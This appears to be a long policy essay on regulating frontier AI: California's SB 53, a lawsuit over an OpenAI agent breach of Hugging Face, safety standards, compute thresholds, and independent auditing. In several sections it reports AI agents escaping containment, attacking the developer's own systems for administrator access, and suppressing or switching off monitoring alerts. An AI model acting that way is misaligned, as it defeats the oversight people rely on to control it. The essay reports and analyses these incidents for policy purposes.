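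A report would have added little in this case. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The report would also have gone to the state rather than the public. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI published more than the laws require.

The narrow definition does more damage when no victim speaks up. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. The company had not disclosed the incident. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that one either.

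### What outsiders could examine

The fullest outside account exists because OpenAI agreed to give access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and to Redwood Research. Their review covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May.

At OpenAI's request, the reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the reviewers did a good job but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

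Those failures matter most for judging the paperwork. If OpenAI had a sound procedure for containing tests and staff skipped it, the breach is an example of box-checking. If no procedure covered a test like this one, the documents were incomplete, and staff could have followed them all without preventing the breach. The two problems need different remedies. The public record partly supports both explanations. The framework's promises mostly concern later stages, but California alleges that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies.

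### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and sued on November 16. The suit relies on two older, more general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

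Neither the complaint's opening allegations nor the main press accounts of the suit mention SB 53, but a violation of the law could still support the unfair-competition claim.

Relying on the older laws has practical advantages. The state's own emergency office had said that the breach wasn't reportable, which would make it awkward to sue over a missing report. SB 53's main remedy is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The civil penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, though the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

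The older laws also let Bonta ask for something closer to a substantive standard. At a press conference, he compared AI to cars and toys and said, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). SB 53 contains no such rule. A court that ordered OpenAI to remove the danger would have to decide what proper safeguards are.

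According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The two figures may not count the same things, since a company might include a brief, harmless escape in one list but not the other. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the incidents, because the law generally requires reports only of incidents that involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

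The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents over the summer, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. The state still has to prove its charge that OpenAI misled people about how well it had the problem under control, but the other labs' incidents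 don't rebut that charge.

### Published statements as evidence

In its complaint, the state calls OpenAI's public claims of robust monitoring and secure testing environments misleading. It also cites the company's own admissions. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

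Punishing false reassurance gives a company a reason to check its claims before making them, but quoting its admissions in a lawsuit gives it a reason to stop publishing them. A cautious lawyer might respond to this lawsuit by cutting both the reassurances and the admissions, and the public would be worse off without the admissions. Without the October report, for example, outsiders might not know that OpenAI's agents could disable the company's monitoring.

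Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. KQED noted at the time that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, though other developers may also have had them.

Statements can also have legal effects in states that have no frontier AI law. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general and 14 others wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demanding that the company preserve its records. Their letter repeatedly quoted OpenAI's post about the breach to describe the incident and specify which records to keep (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

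It also asked OpenAI to stop its internal tests of advanced hacking until the company could show that it could run them safely. The request is understandable after an escape, but OpenAI needs those tests to learn whether a model has reached a High or Critical rating, so a long halt could leave the company and the state knowing less about the danger.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major lab to request changes to SB 53.

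Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be needed anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often can't afford to comply with regulation. The concern is weaker if the new duties, like most of SB 53, apply only to large developers. Calvin, a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

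OpenAI's proposal would close the gap that mattered most in July, but it defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets that definition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Because that attack involved no third party, the monitoring duty might not cover the most worrying kind of incident, in which models undermine the people supervising them. OpenAI's separate request for stronger cybersecurity does address models that get around internal controls.

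Five days after making the request, OpenAI said in its report on the breach that it was already adding monitoring and tightening its test environments. The amendment would therefore change little at OpenAI right away, but it would bind the company's rivals and stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the new monitoring once it became expensive.

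## Would government safety standards work better, or go out of date sooner?

Even with the monitoring that OpenAI requested, SB 53 would let each company decide how much safety is enough. Several proposals from 2026 would have a government decide instead.

For hacking tests like the one that went wrong in July, a procedural rule might make a company describe how it contains its agents, and OpenAI could have met that rule with a paragraph about secure environments. A substantive standard might make the company prove in a drill that it can stop every agent within five minutes, which a written description could not satisfy. But a drill with a hundred agents proves little once companies run ten thousand, or once agents learn to hide copies of themselves. Until somebody rewrote the standard, a company could pass every drill and still lose control of its agents.

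Some standards go out of date sooner than others. A required score on a fixed set of questions may mean little after a year, while a requirement that companies be able to shut down their models will probably make sense for as long as they run them.

### The case for set standards

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. His order revived the "kill switch" from SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Four outside experts then advised on a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on November 18.

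The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would undergo independent testing during training and around release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

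Legislators still have to decide what the baselines would require. A rule for all developers avoids arguments about who counts as "frontier", but a rule that a five-person startup can afford to follow will probably require little of OpenAI unless its requirements increase with the danger.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal safety standards. Developers would keep writing their own frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum requirements for each framework and update them on a fixed cycle. The frameworks would cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, a developer would have to explain why its tests are good enough and which results would require it to act.

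ARI mainly argues that binding a company to its own plan achieves little if the company can rewrite the plan at will, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February. Under the blueprint, the regulator could change the technical requirements from one cycle to the next, but never in a way that made the public less safe. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled it. Such a rule would make it much harder for a company to release a model based on its own reading of a disputed clause, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

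When one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone. That would spread good practice, but it would also give companies a reason to hide expensive safeguards they don't want to be required to keep. The ban on lowering safety margins could also make useless tests hard to drop, because the regulator would first have to show that the replacement protects people at least as well, and someone would probably contest that.

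ARI also says that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, using criteria it hasn't specified. If so, a company that avoids written standards may still face government intervention without knowing in advance what would trigger it.

### The case for gathering evidence first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn against hasty rules in their guide to SB 53, but accept that waiting can also leave people exposed to serious harm. They call this an "evidence dilemma" and see SB 53 as a way to ease it, because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

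A safety standard written early could miss risks that emerge later. Lawmakers writing a testing standard in 2024 might have focused on chatbots that help a novice make a weapon. They probably would not have thought to require a test of whether hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack that nobody ordered.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It favors rules based on risks that have already appeared, because researchers haven't agreed on how to define dangerous behavior in AI. A narrow law also lets companies try different safeguards, so lawmakers can see which ones work.

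Neither source assumes disclosure will always be enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want California to get better information about serious incidents and respond to self-improving AI. Reason warns that the quarterly summaries of internal risk could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. It expects legislators to turn to stronger measures if that happens. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie guide, two contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third to the state office that receives the companies' reports.

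The argument for waiting depends on the law producing useful evidence, and so far it has produced little that the public can see. Public information about the July breach came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, independent reviewers and a lawsuit under older laws. State officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries. The emergency services office must publish its first anonymized report on incidents by January 1, 2027, but the report can cover only those that meet the law's narrow definition.

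Waiting also makes evidence hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests. If a government required one common hacking test, officials could compare five companies directly, even if the test stayed in use for only a year. A temporary standard can therefore serve the same purpose that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues cite in defending disclosure.

### What 10^26 operations catches in late 2026

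SB 53's computing threshold shows how a fixed number can go out of date. Its figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written after the SB 1047 veto, explains that lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, so its duties can begin early. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. In 2024 the most capable models had been trained with 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold applied to the next generation.

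Some models have since crossed the threshold, but according to ARI only the largest training runs do. Meanwhile, developers need less computation over time to train equally capable models. Reason uses a rule of thumb that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from October 2023 with about a fifth of the computation.

The table applies SB 53 to four invented cases.

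| Model | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| A leading company's new flagship, 3×10^26 operations | Everything |
| The same company's cheaper model, trained separately with 4×10^25 operations, as good at hacking as the flagship of two years earlier | No report on this model |
| A startup's 2×10^26 model; the startup has raised $10 billion but has little revenue | A basic report and incident reports, with no fine for skipping them |
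| A mediocre model from an inefficient 1.5×10^26 run, at a company with $600 million in revenue | Everything |

The threshold still covers the companies that build the strongest models. The models it misses will probably be cheaper ones with abilities that counted as frontier a year or two ago. Companies and researchers understand those abilities better by then, but criminals can still use them. ARI would keep the 10^26 threshold for now but replace the revenue test with a test of whether a company spent $100 million on training in the past year, which would cover the startup.

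Training computation also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company runs at once or what tools the company gives them. This limitation didn't matter in July, because SB 53 already covered OpenAI.

Raising or lowering a numerical limit only works while the number still measures the right thing. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations per second it could perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*.

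The EU's definition is less likely to go out of date, because the Commission can also apply the systemic-risk duties to a model below the computing threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. An early version of SB 1047 similarly covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Definitions like these last longer but are harder to apply, because a company may not know whether its model is covered until someone has assessed its abilities.

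*Legal Considerations* also suggests regulating unfamiliar models, much as the EPA regulates new chemicals. The agency keeps a list of substances already in use, and a company needs clearance to make anything that isn't on it. A model would drop out of the frontier category once regulators understood it, so the definition would update automatically. But someone would have to decide when a model was familiar enough, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

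### How SB 53 lost its power to update

California has twice considered letting officials change the threshold. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new computing thresholds from 2027, but not change the accompanying $100 million training cost. SB 53 originally let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an early analysis that this would keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements".

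Legislators then replaced the power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) uses the same phrase to describe these recommendations. If legislators adopted the first recommendations in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's order introduced the figure.

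Some caution about the original power was reasonable, because the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and could have used that power to widen the group of companies open to a lawsuit. Giving the power to a different agency would have met that objection without sending every change back to the Legislature.

The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm, which helps explain why OpenAI didn't have to report the July breach. A power to adjust the definition of a developer wouldn't have closed that gap, so lawmakers who want a law to keep up with AI have to delegate authority over more than the computing threshold.

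### Europe's missing standards

Standards can also fail by not being ready on time, as happened in Europe. Besides its duties for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It sets broad requirements and relies on technical standards to supply the detail. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and companies faced legal duties without an agreed way to meet them.

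On June 29, 2026, the Council approved the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the rules had been due to apply that August. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, and another group will follow in August 2028, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, stay the same.

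In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Someone who wanted stronger rules could equally complain that the EU had left people unprotected for 16 more months.

By contrast, the code of practice for general-purpose models came out about ten weeks late, but the duties it explains began on schedule. The code leaves much more for companies to decide, which probably made it quicker to write. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the high-risk standards have to suit thousands of products in many industries, while the code's safety chapter concerns a handful of developers. A frontier standard would be closer to the code in that respect.

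The California experts recommend that state standards refer to national and international ones. This would save work and spare companies from conflicting rules, but it would also make California depend on the pace of committees like those in Europe.

The EU's amendment also shows that lawmakers can move quickly under pressure. They passed it within about eight months of the Commission proposing it, and used it to postpone the rules and to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

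### Legal limits on fast updating in the United States

A federal agency can set AI standards only if Congress gives it the power. Mark and Scher (2025) found in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing agency had specific authority over what AI models can do. Recent Supreme Court decisions affect how Congress would have to write a law granting that authority.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide what the statute means, though an agency may still persuade them. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that this included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing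 that anything over one horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 because its reading was reasonable. Today, the judge would choose the better reading, unless the judge found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

The decision matters less if Congress states plainly that an agency may define "frontier model". But a narrow permission can also go out of date. An agency authorized only to set a computing threshold might not be allowed to switch to test scores if computation stopped being a good measure.

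A very broad permission may also fail under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power-plant rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that it would cover a system for approving AI models. Congress would therefore have to foresee and spell out the kinds of changes an agency might need to make, which is difficult with such an unpredictable technology.

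Standards for what a model may write could also conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think a court might treat mandatory safety tests as restrictions on the content of speech, which courts rarely uphold. They expect a rule against helping people make biological weapons to have a good chance of being upheld because it is narrow and serves national security. They also suggest basing the tests on industry standards to help show that the rule is narrow. But the auto safety agency avoided lawsuits by requiring what manufacturers already did, which added little safety.

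The First Amendment binds the states too, but *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine apply to federal agencies. California courts would review the state's standards under state law, so California may be able to delegate updates to an agency more easily than the federal government can.

### Faster ways to change a rule, and what they cost

Lawmakers can make rules easier to update, but most ways of doing so give companies less warning or the public less chance to object.

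| Method | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated definition | An agency can change who or what the law covers without a new statute | Unelected officials decide who is covered, and companies can sue over how far the power goes |
| Guidance | Officials can explain how they read the law within weeks | The public need not get a say, and companies can ignore it in theory |
| Skipping public comment | A new rule can take effect almost at once | Mistakes come to light only afterward, and a court may reject the reason for haste |
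| Scheduled review | Officials have to reconsider the rule on a fixed date | It takes up staff time, gives lobbyists a regular opening and can itself become a formality |
| Expiry date | A rule that lawmakers don't renew disappears | A useful protection also disappears if they are deadlocked |
| Emergency order | Officials can stop a dangerous activity immediately | The company may get no hearing first, and officials may abuse the power |

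Federal agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", such as when holding one would be contrary to the public interest. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule against selling certain AI chips to China took effect. Congress can also shorten the comment period, set a deadline for the final rule, or exempt it from White House review, which typically adds several months.

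If public comments improve decisions, as research on environmental reviews suggests, these shortcuts lead to worse decisions. AI companies know the most about the technology and can afford to comment on everything, so a short comment period may hurt outside researchers more than it hurts OpenAI. An agency could reduce the harm by issuing an urgent rule first, taking comments afterward and setting an early date to revise it.

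On December 7, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may spend on self-improving AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Quarterly changes could keep up with the technology better than any yearly report to the Legislature. They would also leave outsiders little time to examine each limit before the next one replaced it, and expose a small office to steady pressure from companies with a great deal at stake.

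ARI's blueprint combines several of the methods. The regulator would review its standards and the computing threshold on a fixed cycle, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, so the expiry date does more to protect against a regulator that has become useless or harmful than against an outdated test. Companies that dislike the system could also wait for it to expire.

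Senior federal officials could immediately halt a model's development or use to address dangers that the standards haven't anticipated. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This process would give a company far more protection than the unexplained interventions ARI describes, while letting officials act before a judge hears the case. But the government could have trouble meeting the evidence requirement if the company holds most of the evidence.

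## Who should check the documents, and who should pay the checker?

Whether a government or the company itself sets the safety standard, someone has to check whether the company meets it. California's experts called in November for independent testing of AI models, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In most industries the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

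### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and the results go to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, the factory picked the auditor and paid the fee.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They describe the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff from outside the audit firms later repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings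 matched the repeated measurements.

Under the old arrangement, many audits were false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in chimney smoke, when 59 percent did, and an implausible number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests the old incentives had corrupted firms that were capable of honest work.

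Average pollution from the factories also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment for these audits in 2015.

The regulator made all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. For example, paying auditors from a common pool might achieve little if factories still chose them, because an auditor could still lose work by being strict.

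### Inspections by lottery

A second study looked at government inspectors instead of private auditors. For about a decade from 1996, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection sites at random from employers in dangerous industries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They found that an inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent. They estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and found no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often.

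More inspections don't always help. In a later experiment, the Gujarat team had the regulator roughly double its visits to a random group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. Officials had already used their judgment to visit the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to factories with less to fix. Random inspection is therefore most useful where officials can't tell in advance which sites have the worst problems.

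### The same tools at an AI company

Officials could inspect all of the handful of large AI developers, so they don't need a lottery to choose among them. They could still draw lots to decide which assessor visits which company, and which model or commitment the assessor examines. Suppose a company's safety framework contains forty commitments and staff have quietly skipped four. An assessor with time to examine only eight, picked by lot, has about a 60 percent chance of catching at least one of the four. If the lots are drawn after the year has ended, the company can't tidy up those eight in advance.

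In a common pool, each large developer would pay a levy and a public body would hire the assessors. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), suggested a similar arrangement, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer for money.

Re-checking is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could put a probe in the same chimney. A second team of AI assessors could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, with the same tools, and compare scores. But it could not re-measure a judgment such as "the remaining risk is low", and many of the most important statements in an AI risk report are of that kind.

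Both experiments also gave the checkers access to the workplace. A Gujarat auditor who read just the factory's records would have learned only what its managers chose to record. For AI, the equivalent of the factory floor includes unreleased models, the logs of what they do inside the company, and the staff who work with them.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In a pilot, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance but acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. The following May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

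In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing.

METR's assessment, published on November 5, went much further. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the only area where the company still promises to delay a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR stationed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

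METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the speed-up as about two would have been more informative.

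METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be hard to apply to it. Only someone who read both versions could see that Anthropic had left out its doubts about the number two, on which the threshold depended.

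Access to unreleased models also made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader with data on only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Scores from Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's publication may not have prompted this statement, because Anthropic had already warned investors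 that it might meet the threshold soon.

### What the public could not see

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential information could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

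The remaining evidence is weaker than the conclusion. METR's main public measure, an index built from many test scores, suggests a rate of progress 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anyone who accepts the doubling has to trust METR's reading of data the public can't inspect. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

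The October and November reviews suggest a trade-off. Anthropic did not need to cut anything from a review that relied on its own report. Once assessors had access to the raw data, they learned much more but could publish a much smaller share of what they learned.

### California's two laws and a federal bill

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires any company to be audited. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Auditors may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

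The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, creates a public registry. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. Auditors may not evaluate their own work. Individuals may not audit a company where they had major responsibility for the same subject in the past 12 months, and they may not seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year afterward. The final law dropped that restriction, so auditors can apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

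An auditor's report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access it had, which would reveal if the auditor had relied only on the company's own documents. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The law also gives auditors no right of access.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment. That organization would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding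 an imminent catastrophic risk, and the department could suspend the model.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. If enacted, it would override the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois, and put an untested federal regime in their place.

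| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody, routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | The regulator, by lot | A common pool | A second team, at a random sample of factories |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, with free AI use from Anthropic | Nobody |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State officials can read the reports |
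| California's two laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The state can investigate complaints |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | The developer | The developer | A yearly federal report on whether auditors remain independent |

None of the laws requires auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a common pool or routinely checked by someone who repeats their work. The laws do forbid paying auditors for a particular result, but that rule wouldn't have fixed the old system in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to find a factory compliant even without such a deal because its owner would choose the next year's auditor.

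The federal bill comes closest to the experiment in that an honest finding could have serious consequences for the company. In Gujarat, more honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the violations they reported.

### Legal protection for certified companies

California first considered a much bigger reward for developers that hired a checker. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, the 2025 version of the bill would have let private organizations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to produce evidence to overcome that presumption.

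Supporters of such a trade can argue that, without a mandate, companies need a reason to invite outsiders in. Protection from lawsuits is worth a lot to developers, and it could give those that take expensive precautions an advantage over rivals that take none.

But the reward also raises the value of a false certificate. A Gujarat factory bought a year without trouble from the regulator, while a developer would be buying a defense against claims that might run to billions of dollars. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, the lenient ones would attract the most business. A certificate could also remain valid after the evidence for it is out of date. A certifier might approve a model based on tests in March, and by September users may have connected it to new tools that make it far more dangerous.

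A legal presumption in favor of certified companies would put the burden of proof on the person with the least information. Someone hurt in a cyberattack would have to show what was wrong with a certified company's safeguards, using records that the company holds. Judges in employment cases accepted untested company policies as evidence of compliance even though no statute told them to, and a presumption would write that mistake into law.

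Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the signed version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That is fairer, but a developer will still offer a favorable audit in court and leave the victim's lawyers to discover and request a damning one. The lawyers have a chance of getting it because auditors must keep their records for ten years. A cautious company may therefore never commission an audit, so that there is no damning one to find.

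### Are there enough qualified assessors?

The AI auditing ecosystem is small, as industry groups opposing AB 1405 argued when they called it "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards and too few resources. But a regime for frontier developers wouldn't need thousands of auditors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory outside testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If testing each area at each of five companies took as much work as METR's November assessment, the total would be about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. Biological testing would probably take more.

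The harder problem is keeping skilled assessors. AI companies want the same skills and can pay far more, and two contributors to the Carnegie guide have already left for Anthropic and OpenAI. A common pool could help by paying assessors properly.

It could also pay for computing. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. That doesn't show the findings were wrong, but an investigator shouldn't have to rely on the company under investigation for tools.

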